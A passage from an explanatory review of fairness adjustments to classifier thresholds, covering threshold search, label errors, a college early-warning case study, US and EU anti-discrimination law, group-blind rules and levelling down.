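*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* applied existing models to patients in Maryland and Florida. A model from the US agency that runs Medicare performed poorly in both states, but retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced the bias between groups. The results still varied widely from one hospital to another.

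When the lender searches again, using only very recent data keeps the thresholds current, but a short period contains few applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month and the gap drifts by half a point a month. If the lender uses only the last month's applicants, sampling error leaves a typical gap of about 3.2 points. If it uses the last year's, the data are six months old on average, and drift brings the typical gap to about 3.1 points. Four months of data give a typical gap of about 1.9 points, close to the best possible. The best period is shorter if more people apply or the gap drifts faster.

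The lender also has to search for thresholds again whenever it changes how many people it approves. Xian and Zhao point out that moving a fair rule's thresholds to change the acceptance rate can make the rule unfair.

### Wrong group labels

If the records list some people under the wrong group, the search equalises selection rates across the recorded groups, not the real ones. Suppose that a random 10% of each group in the worked example are recorded as members of the other group, and that the scores are still right. The search then ends at thresholds of about 0.57 and 0.41, which make the recorded selection rates exactly equal. The real rates are 56.2% in group 1 and 47.0% in group 0. About 9 points of the original 25-point gap remain, and the lender can't detect this from its own data.

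Wrong group labels make the recorded groups look more alike than the real ones, so the search moves the thresholds too little. The classifier then also applies the other group's threshold to a tenth of each group.

The lender can find the problem by asking a random sample of people again which group they belong to. A sample of 1,000 people would usually reveal a gap of 9 points, since the standard error is about 3 points. The lender can also use the answers to estimate how often each label is wrong, and then replace the labels with probabilities of membership when it measures the gap. Xian and Zhao prove that if these probabilities are right on average among people with the same predictions, a rule built from them still meets the tolerance.

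### Six methods tested on student records

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test outside lending, in which several of these failures occurred together. The test covered early warning systems, which colleges use to find new students at risk of not finishing their programmes. Colleges usually buy these systems and cannot change the model, so adjusting its outputs is one of their few options.

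The team obtained 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the college's own system, so they trained gradient boosting models of the same general kind on half of the records. They used a quarter to calibrate the scores and configure six fairness methods, then tested the methods unchanged on the remaining 42,138 students. A "yes" means the model predicts that the student will succeed, and an adviser contacts only the students who get a "no".

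International students were the smaller group, but the calibrated model predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. The table shows how four of the methods changed these rates. It includes a second version of reject option classification, which uses a threshold of 0.4 for the group it favours and 0.6 for the other.

| Method | Domestic | International | Gap, points |
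|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, no adjustment | 76% | 92% | 16 |
| One optimised threshold for everyone | 79% | 92% | 12 |
| Reject option, favouring the smaller group | 71% | 92% | 21 |
| Reject option, favouring the group with the lower rate | 79% | 88% | 9 |
| Bias mitigation, favouring the smaller group | 76% | 96% | 20 |
| Group-specific thresholds, aiming at 50% | 47% | 44% | −3 |

The reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap because the team's code treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. Bias mitigation, which reverses predictions that seem to depend on group membership, changed 706 predictions, all for international students. When the team set both methods to favour the group with the lower rate instead, the reject option nearly halved the original gap, but bias mitigation changed nothing. The bisection search described earlier avoids choosing a group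 by its size, because it starts by measuring which group has the higher rate. McConvey and colleagues add that even a lower rate does not prove that a group is disadvantaged.

Optimisation lowered the threshold slightly, from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46 depending on the attribute, and changed only 2% to 3% of the predictions. But this method, a simplified version of GetFair, sets a single threshold for everyone, so the result provides little evidence about what group-specific thresholds can do.

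The group-specific thresholds produced nearly equal rates of predicted success across groups, but the published error rates imply that accuracy fell from 84% to about 64%. Most of that loss occurred because the team set the method to predict success for half of each group, when the model had been predicting it for 82% of students overall. Advisers would have had to contact half of all students, although the team considered 8% to 25% realistic. A common rate near 82% would have meant contacting about 18%, and a search for the most accurate common rate would have chosen 50% only if the scores supported it.

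Tied scores are a more likely cause of the remaining 3-point gap than sampling error, which is only about 0.7 points for the two datasets together with this many students. The team used isotonic regression, which gives many students the same score. If the thresholds excluded everyone tied at the cut-off, groups would end up below the 50% target, as every group with thousands of students did.

As a side effect, calibration also raised the share of struggling students whom the model wrongly expected to succeed, from 37% to 44% for domestic students and from 41% to 56% for international students. The gap between the two groups tripled, from about 4 points to more than 12, though McConvey and colleagues call the widening slight.

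The data could not support any conclusion about small groups. The test set contained 42 students whose gender the college listed as unknown, a category that mixed non-binary students, students who had declined to answer, and missing records. Only 18 of them succeeded, so when group-specific thresholds raised their true positive rate from 67% to 72%, the difference was one student. The team could not test whether being the first in the family to attend college mattered, because the college had recorded this for only 47% of students.

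The title refers to adjustments that improve the fairness measure on an institution's dashboard while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. In the clearest case, a method that reverses selected predictions brought the true positive rates of women and men to over 99%, which would look good in a report that covered only equal opportunity. But it did so by predicting success for almost everyone, and the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

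Like most such work, the study used past records. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* did too. It adjusted the thresholds of a random forest to make its accuracy more similar across ethnic groups while constraining false negative rates. Tests on past records can't show how advisers, doctors or patients would respond to the new decisions.

### A test protocol

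1. Before looking at any results, write down the fairness measure, the tolerance, the groups to compare and the smallest group for which the data can support a conclusion.
2. Split the data into three parts, for training, setting thresholds and testing. Include extra people from small groups in the last two.
3. Compare scores with outcomes in each group and recalibrate if necessary. Then search to a tolerance below the real one.
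4. Apply the fixed thresholds to the test data once. Accept them only if the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors is within the tolerance.
5. For each group, report the number of people, the selection rate, both error rates and the number of decisions that changed in each direction.
6. Check a random sample of group labels, and repeat steps 3 to 5 on recent applicants at intervals that suit the number of applicants and the speed of drift.

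Step 4 is demanding because, with 10,000 people for setting the thresholds, another 10,000 for the test and a tolerance of 5 points, the measured gap has to be below 3.3 points. To pass 95% of the time in the worked example, the lender should keep searching until the gap is about 1 point. This makes accuracy 0.34 points lower than stopping at 5 points would.

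## Legal limits on using group membership, and rules that do without it

Under group-specific thresholds, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex, which the law often forbids. An employer or lender may therefore want a group-blind rule, which makes decisions without taking group membership as an input. Such a rule can still reduce disparity by estimating each person's group from their other data, but it is usually less accurate and raises its own legal and ethical problems.

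### Employment in the United States

The clearest ban covers employment tests. Under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, now in the U.S. Code (2011), employers may not adjust test scores or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race norming, in which government employment offices converted results on a common aptitude test into percentiles within each applicant's racial group. An employer who then took everyone above the 70th percentile was using a different raw cutoff for each group, which is how group-specific thresholds achieve demographic parity. It is less clear whether a model that scores CVs counts as an employment test.

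Even where that ban does not apply, the employer faces the general rule against disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. The rule covers any decision explicitly based on a protected characteristic and, as Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) note in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, the deliberate use of a stand-in for one, such as a literacy test for voters. The applicant only has to show that race or sex was a motivating factor. With group-specific thresholds, group membership decides the outcome for everyone whose score lies between the two thresholds. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group can bring such claims on the same terms as anyone else.

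US law also recognises disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another without good reason. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to the summary on Justia, the appeals court had allowed a power company to require a diploma and test scores because it found no discriminatory purpose, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, an applicant bringing such a case first shows, usually with statistics, that the practice substantially harms a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

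An employer can therefore be held liable for using one threshold because of its effects, or for using two because they treat people differently. Balanced overall results are no defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had set a pass mark of 65 for everyone on a promotion test because a mark of 70 would have failed too many Black candidates. According to the appeals court ruling on Justia, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed. The state then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than White ones. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test's effects, because each Black candidate who failed had a right to compete equally.

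In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few minority firefighters had done well. But the Court still allowed employers to consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to every group. Lipton and colleagues compare group-blind training to this kind of test design.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 includes it and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The order also does not make group-specific thresholds lawful.

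### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars lenders from using most of these characteristics to evaluate creditworthiness. A US bank therefore could not lawfully adopt the thresholds for race or sex in the lending examples above, which are meant to illustrate the mathematics.

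Regulation B also generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because the government collects this information to monitor lending. So a car lender may lack the group labels it needs to train a group-blind rule, and would have to guess them from names and addresses.

From 1977, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, has removed the test. The new rule was published on April 22, 2026, with an effective date of July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The agency had already changed its practice. It told Congress in the spring that it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

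The CFPB holds that the Act never authorised claims based on effects alone. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, objects that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading. Mortgage lenders also face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court allowed such claims in 2015.

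The same rule also limits special purpose credit programs, the only way lenders could openly favor a disadvantaged group. The Act lets lenders set up these programs for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that the new rule prohibits or restricts programs that select customers by race, sex or religion. US lenders now have less reason to reduce disparity and fewer lawful ways to use group membership to do so.

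### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats most systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. EU data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

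These conditions suit a group-blind rule better than group-specific thresholds. A provider can use ethnic data to build and test a group-blind rule, then delete the data. With group-specific thresholds, the provider needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system is in use.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems built by others. It also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". Neither change concerns equal-treatment law, which determines whether the resulting decisions are lawful.

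Under EU equal-treatment law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Accurate statistics generally do not justify it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk data. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, is lawful if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

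EU law allows positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but the Court of Justice has interpreted this narrowly. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented, as long as the employer considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that put a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex ahead of a better qualified one. Setting a lower threshold for one group does much the same thing automatically. These cases concerned sex and public jobs, and courts might view credit or ethnicity differently, but the rulings make group-specific thresholds hard to defend.

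### Are different thresholds discrimination?

Group-specific thresholds can be seen as discrimination because changing only an applicant's group can change the decision. Under thresholds of 0.58 for group 1 and 0.38 for group 0, an applicant with a score of 0.45 gets a loan in group 0 but not in group 1. The person refused may never have benefited from belonging to group 1.

One reply is that equal scores do not always mean equal prospects. If a model overstates every repayment probability in group 0 by 0.1, a common threshold of 0.5 requires a 50% chance of repayment from group 1 but only 40% from group 0. Raising group 0's threshold to 0.6 would require a 50% chance from both. This is a good argument for correcting inaccurate scores, but it does not justify different thresholds when the scores are accurate and the lender's only aim is parity. The US ban on different cut-offs in employment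 tests has no exception for correcting scores or for achieving parity.

Another reply is that a group-blind rule looks lawful but may be equivalent to a rule that uses group membership. To build a group-blind rule for parity, the lender uses everyone's group membership in training to change how many people in each group are approved. Lipton and colleagues consider the extreme case in which an applicant's other data reveal the group exactly. Any rule that uses both the data and the group can then be rewritten to make the same decisions from the data alone. They argue that the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect than the original.

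The counterargument is that the law often allows people to choose a general rule with its effects in mind, as *Ricci* does for test design, as long as the rule doesn't decide anyone's case by their own group. That defence is stronger for a lender who picks the fairer of two equally accurate models than for one who estimates each applicant's race and moves the threshold accordingly. Estimating race this way resembles deliberately using a stand-in for race, which US law counts as disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues use the term "treatment disparity" for rules that formally use group membership, because the legal status of such rules is still under debate.

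### Deriving the group-blind rule

The most accurate group-blind rule estimates each applicant's group. Let η(x) be the probability that an applicant with data x would repay, and g(x) the probability that the applicant belongs to group 1. As before, p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population.

When the lender knew the group, approving someone added 1/p₁ to the disparity in selection rates if the person was in group 1, and −1/p₀ if the person was in group 0. Without that knowledge, the lender has to use the average of the two:

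w(x) = g(x)/p₁ − (1 − g(x))/p₀ = (g(x) − p₁)/(p₁p₀).

Zeng and colleagues show that the disparity is still a population average of decisions times weights, so the argument behind group-specific thresholds applies with the new weight. The lender should approve when

η(x) > 1/2 + (t/2) · (g(x) − p₁)/(p₁p₀).

The threshold now varies from person to person. If group 1 makes up 60% of applicants and t = 0.1, the thresholds are:

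| Estimated probability of being in group 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.583 |
| 90% | 0.563 |
| 60% | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 0.375 |

An applicant whose data give no information about their group has a 60% chance of being in group 1, the same as the average applicant, and faces the ordinary threshold. When the data identify an applicant's group with certainty, the rule applies that group's threshold for the same t.

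The lender therefore needs a second model, trained on past applicants whose group is known, to estimate g(x).

For equal opportunity, the second model has to estimate h(x), the probability that someone with data x belongs to group 1 given that the person would repay. With r₁ and r₀ again standing for the shares of the population who belong to each group and would repay, the lender should approve when

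η(x) · [2 − t · (h(x)/r₁ − (1 − h(x))/r₀)] > 1.

Hou and Zhang get both probabilities from one model that predicts which of four categories a person falls into: repayers or defaulters, in group 1 or group 0.

### Why bisection can fail

With the true probabilities, the disparity still never rises as t grows. With estimates, it can.

A lender that knows an applicant's group also knows how refusing that applicant would change the disparity. Refusing someone in group 1 narrows it, while refusing someone in group 0 widens it. A group-blind rule has to rely on the second model's estimate of the applicant's group. If that model wrongly rates some group 0 applicants as likely members of group 1, raising t leads the lender to refuse them, which widens the disparity.

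Suppose the held-out data contain 500 people from each group, the gap in selection rates is 12 points and the tolerance is 10. As t rises, the lender refuses more people in three stages:

| Refused at this stage | From group 1 | From group 0 | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 12 | 28 | 12.2 points |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 4.2 points |

The second model was badly wrong about the 40 people in the middle row. The lender could have stopped after 25 refusals, when the gap was already within the tolerance. But if bisection tests a value of t just after the middle stage, where the gap is 12.2 points, it rules out every smaller t as too small, including the best one. The lender then refuses more people than necessary.

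Hou and Zhang therefore suggest a grid search, which tests values of t across the whole range and keeps the smallest one that meets the tolerance. They still used bisection in their experiments and found that it worked well, so severe failures may be rare. A full search takes little computation, because the program can sort people by the t at which their decisions change, as before. Here a person's decision changes at t = (2η(x) − 1)/w(x), if it changes at all.

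### The cost of group-blindness

A group-blind rule can never do better than the best rule that may also use group membership, because a rule that may use membership can also leave it out. The difference depends on how well the other data predict group membership.

The size of t again measures the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed. When the lender knows the group, t for equal opportunity never exceeds r₁, the upper end of the earlier search. Hou and Zhang show that for a group-blind rule, in some populations, t grows in proportion to 1/δ as the tolerance δ shrinks.

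This happens because changing a decision does little for parity when the lender is unsure of an applicant's group. Suppose g(x) lies between 55% and 65% for everyone, and group 1 is again 60% of applicants. The weight for demographic parity is then at most 0.21, compared with 1.67 for a known member of group 1. Each refusal narrows the gap by at most an eighth as much as refusing a known member would, so the lender has to reverse many more decisions.

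In that population, though, the lender would have little disparity to remove. A rule based on data that barely distinguish the groups cannot select them at very different rates, and with these numbers the gap cannot exceed about 10 percentage points. If the data identify the group exactly, a group-blind rule can do as well as one that uses group membership. It should fall furthest short between these extremes, where the data distinguish the groups well enough to create a large gap but not well enough to correct it precisely.

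Hou and Zhang measured the loss of accuracy under equal opportunity in the simulation they used to test their margin. They had designed the population themselves, so they could also calculate the lowest possible error rates.

| Tolerance, points | Lowest possible error, group known | Lowest possible error, group-blind | Their method, group known | Their method, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
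| 8 | 16.1% | 26.3% | 18.3% | 31.2% |
| 14 | 15.7% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 28.6% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 25.3% |

Tightening the tolerance from 20 points to 8 raises the lowest possible error by 0.6 points when the rule knows the group and by 4.6 points when it does not. For the fitted rules, error rises by 1.3 and 5.9 points, respectively. The fitted group-blind rule is also further from the best possible one, because it depends on a second estimated model and a large t magnifies that model's mistakes. Hou and Zhang warn that a group-blind rule may have no useful predictive power when the tolerance is very strict and data are limited.

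On Adult, by contrast, the group-blind rule was almost as accurate as the rule that used each person's sex. At a tolerance of 4 points, both had an error rate of 15.1%. This is probably because Adult records marital status and family relationship, including whether someone is a husband or a wife, so the second model can often predict a person's sex. A group-blind rule loses the least accuracy when it comes closest to using group membership, which is also when Lipton and colleagues' legal objection is strongest.

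### Bias scores

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, reach the same kind of rule from another direction. They start with the decisions of an ordinary model and ask which ones to reverse. Each person gets a bias score, which for demographic parity is

b(x) = w(x)/(2η(x) − 1).

The numerator is the estimated change in the disparity from approving the person. The denominator's size shows how confident the model is, and its sign shows which decision it made. When the bias score b(x) is positive, reversing the decision reduces the disparity, and b(x) is the reduction per expected error. If group 1 has the higher selection rate, the lender reverses every decision with b(x) above 1/t, which is equivalent to the group-blind rule.

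In the earlier example, t = 0.1, so the lender reverses a decision when the bias score is above 1/t = 10. One approved applicant has a 55% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of being in group 1, which gives a score of 1.25/0.1 = 12.5. Another has a 60% chance of repaying and certainly belongs to group 1, which gives 1.67/0.2 = 8.3. The lender reverses only the first approval, although it is less sure of that applicant's group, because the applicant was a borderline case.

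Chen and colleagues try the bias score of every person in the validation data as the cut-off and keep the most accurate rule within the tolerance. Because they test every score, the search does not depend on the disparity falling steadily. They also prove that errors in the two models mainly reduce accuracy. The disparity exceeds the tolerance only by an amount that shrinks as the validation set grows, because the search measures disparity using people's recorded groups.

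Equalized odds needs two bias scores, one for repayers and one for defaulters. The lender plots everyone by their two scores and looks for a straight line that separates the decisions to reverse from those to keep. One search tries every line through two points in a sample. Chen and colleagues used 3,000 points on the Adult dataset, which gives about 4.5 million lines, so they also offer a faster search that tries a fixed set of directions.

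On the CelebA attractiveness task, with sex as the protected attribute, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 81.9% and an equalized odds gap of 23.8 points. The rule that doesn't use group membership, with a tolerance of 5 points, had an accuracy of 80.1% and a gap of 2.2 points. The method of Hardt and colleagues, which uses group membership, had an accuracy of 71.7% and a gap of 3.8 points. This comparison isn't evidence that ignoring the group improves accuracy, because it covers only one older group-based method, which always aims for exact equality.

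The method did worse on COMPAS, which had about 3,200 people for training and 1,056 for setting the rule. Accuracy dropped sharply as the tolerance tightened, and the gaps on new data were well above the tolerance. A thresholding method that used each person's race did better. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the dataset, which they say was too small to estimate both models reliably.

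### FRAPPÉ

FRAPPÉ, a method by Ţifrea and colleagues that adds a trained correction to an existing model's score, is also group-blind. For a yes-or-no decision, it adds the correction to the log-odds, so a correction of 0.3 has the same effect as lowering a person's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.43.

The correction is thus another threshold that varies from person to person, but the lender trains it instead of calculating it from an estimated group probability. The method can therefore use any fairness measure that works as a training penalty, including measures for continuous attributes such as age. Each setting needs a new correction, but drawing a whole trade-off curve on Adult took 12 and 15 minutes for the FRAPPÉ versions of two methods, including training the original model. The versions that retrained the entire model took 85 and 113 minutes.

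FRAPPÉ is also useful when only a few people have disclosed their group, as when a lender has to rely on volunteers for this information. The part of the training loss that keeps the new scores close to the old ones requires neither group labels nor outcomes, so the lender can compute it for everyone and use the labelled people only for the fairness penalty. In tests on Adult with few group labels, retraining the whole model did little better than approving people at random to close the gap, while FRAPPÉ kept most of its accuracy.

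Ţifrea and colleagues also found that the learned correction on Adult was strongly correlated with marital status and family relationship, even among people of the same sex. They see this as a strength, since these variables help to predict income and so improve the trade-off. It also means that two women with the same original score can receive different corrections because only one is married.

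### Hair length and hiring

Lipton and colleagues object to group-blind methods because a rule that doesn't use group membership can favor a group only by favoring people with traits typical of that group. This can change how people within a group are ranked, based on traits that have nothing to do with merit.

They illustrate this with simulated hiring data on 2,000 people. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and the chance of being hired passed 50% at about ten years. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5, so employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the group with more experience, which contradicts the text and is probably a misprint.)

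Lipton and colleagues then trained a group-blind model with a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the correlation between sex and the decision. The model nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, although under the old practice the simulation's formula gave a woman with 12 years a 99% chance of being hired. Some men with too little experience were hired because their hair was long.

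The most accurate group-blind rule can also refuse one applicant and accept another from the same group who is less likely to repay. In the table of personal thresholds above, a group 0 applicant with a 55% chance of repaying who looks 90% likely to be in group 1 has a threshold of 0.563 and is refused. A group 0 applicant with a 45% chance of repaying who looks 30% likely to be in group 1 has a threshold of 0.438 and gets the loan. Group-specific thresholds never do this, because everyone in a group has the same threshold.

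Lipton and colleagues also used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other data predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Under the group-blind method, 43 applicants lost their places, including five women whose interests, countries or other details resembled those of male applicants.

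The group-blind method also achieved less. The ordinary model admitted women at 71% of the rate for men, and the group-blind method could raise this to 78% at most. Group-specific thresholds raised it slightly above 78% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% while losing less than one point of accuracy. On four of five public datasets, thresholds brought the ratio close to 100% while matching the group-blind method's accuracy. On the fifth, an income dataset, they raised it from 29% to 53%. These comparisons involve one group-blind method, which relies on an approximation. A better one would narrow the gap but could not outperform the best thresholds.

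Group-blind methods can also give developers an incentive to add variables that predict group membership but not the outcome, because these can improve the trade-off even though they make the rule more arbitrary. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, repeats the objection and warns that such rules may amplify the injustices they are meant to reduce.

How much this matters depends on the variables. Marital status may be a poor reason to refuse a loan, but if it helps to predict repayment, it is more relevant than hair length. A lender that cannot legally use group membership could restrict the second model, which predicts group membership, to variables that already improve the repayment model. This would exclude hair length, but the second model would also predict groups less well, so the lender would lose more accuracy for each point of disparity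 removed.

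## Who gains and who loses when the thresholds move

A lender can close a gap in selection rates by approving more people in one group or refusing more in the other, and the parity figure is the same either way. To see who gains and who loses, the lender has to count the people whose decisions change.

### Counting the changed decisions

Only people with scores between a group's old and new thresholds get a different decision. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, enforcing parity raised group 1's threshold from 0.5 to 0.58 and lowered group 0's from 0.5 to 0.38. Among 1,000 applicants, 60 people in group 1 lose a loan, 60 in group 0 gain one, and the other 880 get the same decision as before.

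The sum of these people's scores is the expected number who would repay. The 60 people in group 1 have an average score of 0.54, and the 60 in group 0 average 0.44.

| | Group 1, lose a loan | Group 0, gain a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 32 | 26 |
| Would default | 28 | 34 |

The lender makes 66 new errors (32 + 34) and corrects 54 old ones (28 + 26), a net increase of 12 errors, which accounts for the 1.2-point loss of accuracy we found before. If the lender knows the outcomes in its held-out data, it can count the new and corrected errors directly instead of relying on scores.

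The 26 repayers in group 0 clearly gain, and the 32 in group 1 clearly lose. The effect on the 62 defaulters is harder to judge. Defaulting can leave a borrower worse off than being refused a loan, so the 34 in group 0 may not benefit from their loans, and the 28 in group 1 may be better off without theirs.

### Equal risk, different decisions

Group-specific thresholds can give two people with the same score different decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied the effects of such thresholds on decisions to detain defendants before trial in Broward County, Florida. A positive decision there means jail, so a higher threshold is more lenient.

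They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants and trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without race as an input. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. The table compares three fairness requirements with a single threshold for everyone. Its figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. "Low-risk" detainees are those the single threshold would have released.

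| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Out of 1,000 defendants, equalizing these rates would jail about 51 additional low-risk white defendants and release 51 higher-risk Black defendants.

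Corbett-Davies and colleagues see the single threshold as one important form of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) add in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that most violent offenders know their victims, so detaining a dangerous person mainly benefits that person's own community. If the benefits and drawbacks of detention are also about the same for every defendant, a single threshold is best for each community taken separately.

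Among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, the single threshold detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The argument for equal error rates begins with this gap. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) states the principle behind ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS, which is that a classifier should make mistakes equally often in every group because extra mistakes in one group mean extra harm there. A judge cannot tell in advance which defendants would not commit a violent crime, but a community can still see that more of its harmless members go to jail.

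Treating equal risks equally also requires accurate scores. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. Using the same cut-off for both is therefore harsher on women, and setting the women's cut-off two points higher would come closer to a single standard of risk.

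Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be justified, even when scores are accurate, if the same decision does more harm or good in one group than in another. Detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, or lending more freely to a poorer group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A court can reduce the harm of errors without separate thresholds by collecting better data, detaining fewer people from every group or replacing jail with supervision.

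### Inframarginality

A group's error rates depend on everyone in the group, not just on people near the threshold, so unequal error rates do not show that a threshold is unfair. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. They would compare a lender's marginal applicants, the ones it only just approves, to find out whether it holds two groups to different standards.

With a threshold of 1/2 in the example above, the marginal applicant in each group has a 50% chance of repaying, but the false positive rate is 39% in group 1 and 22% in group 0. If 190 more people from group 1 apply who have no chance of repaying, and the lender refuses them all, group 1's false positive rate falls to 22%. The gap disappears without any change for the original applicants.

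Researchers who study human decisions often have to infer the standard people apply from such rates, because they cannot observe it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that an algorithm's thresholds can be read directly.

The argument doesn't show that the risk scores themselves are fair, though. Black defendants in Broward County had higher scores partly because they had more prior arrests, which may reflect where police patrol. Scores also depend on how much information the model uses about each group, as in the earlier case of the official who ignored white defendants' prior arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a lending example in which a bank scores minority applicants only by neighbourhood and so refuses creditworthy people who live in poor areas. A low true positive rate for that group would be a reason to look for the missing information.

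### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to reaching parity by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine a model that flags patients at risk of lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Lowering the threshold for Black patients finds more of their cancers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the hospital stops lowering it when there are too many false alarms, and a gap remains. Raising the threshold for white patients can still close the gap, but the model then misses more of their cancers and finds no more in Black patients.

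Mittelstadt and colleagues call closing the gap by making one group worse off "levelling down", after an objection in moral philosophy to valuing equality for its own sake. It happens easily because the most accurate way to reach parity is to reverse borderline decisions in both groups. When they ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data with three different fairness measures, one sex's rate rose and the other's fell each time, which the gap alone doesn't show.

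Fairness methods sometimes make every group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering the average true positive rate in every group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports a simulation in which a constraint on the share of positive decisions that are wrong raised that share in both groups.

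Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. The lender sets a floor m for either the selection rate or the true positive rate, and every group's rate must be at least m. Lowering one group's rate doesn't help another group meet the floor.

The best rule still has one threshold per group. In the shopping argument, approving someone in a group below the floor now earns a bonus of t_a/p_a, where t_a ≥ 0 is the price for group a. The lender approves when 2η − 1 + t_a/p_a > 0, or

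η > 1/2 − t_a/(2p_a).

For a group already above the floor, t_a is zero and the threshold stays at 1/2. For any other group, the lender can lower the threshold separately until a share m of the group scores above it, so no threshold rises. For a floor on true positive rates, the threshold is r_a/(2r_a + t_a), which is also never above 1/2.

The table applies two floors to the same 1,000 applicants.

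| Rule | Thresholds, groups 1 and 0 | Selection rates | Lose a loan | Gain a loan | Extra defaults in group 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71.25% |
| Most accurate parity | 0.58, 0.38 | 52.5%, 52.5% | 60 | 60 | 34 | 70.05% |
| Floor of 52.5% | 0.50, 0.38 | 62.5%, 52.5% | 0 | 60 | 34 | 70.53% |
| Floor of 62.5% | 0.50, 0.30 | 62.5%, 62.5% | 0 | 100 | 60 | 69.25% |

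The lower floor helps group 0 as much as parity does, does not make group 1 worse off and is more accurate, but it leaves a 10-point gap between the groups. The higher floor removes the gap but lowers accuracy by 2 points instead of 1.2. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern for women and men in the Adult dataset.

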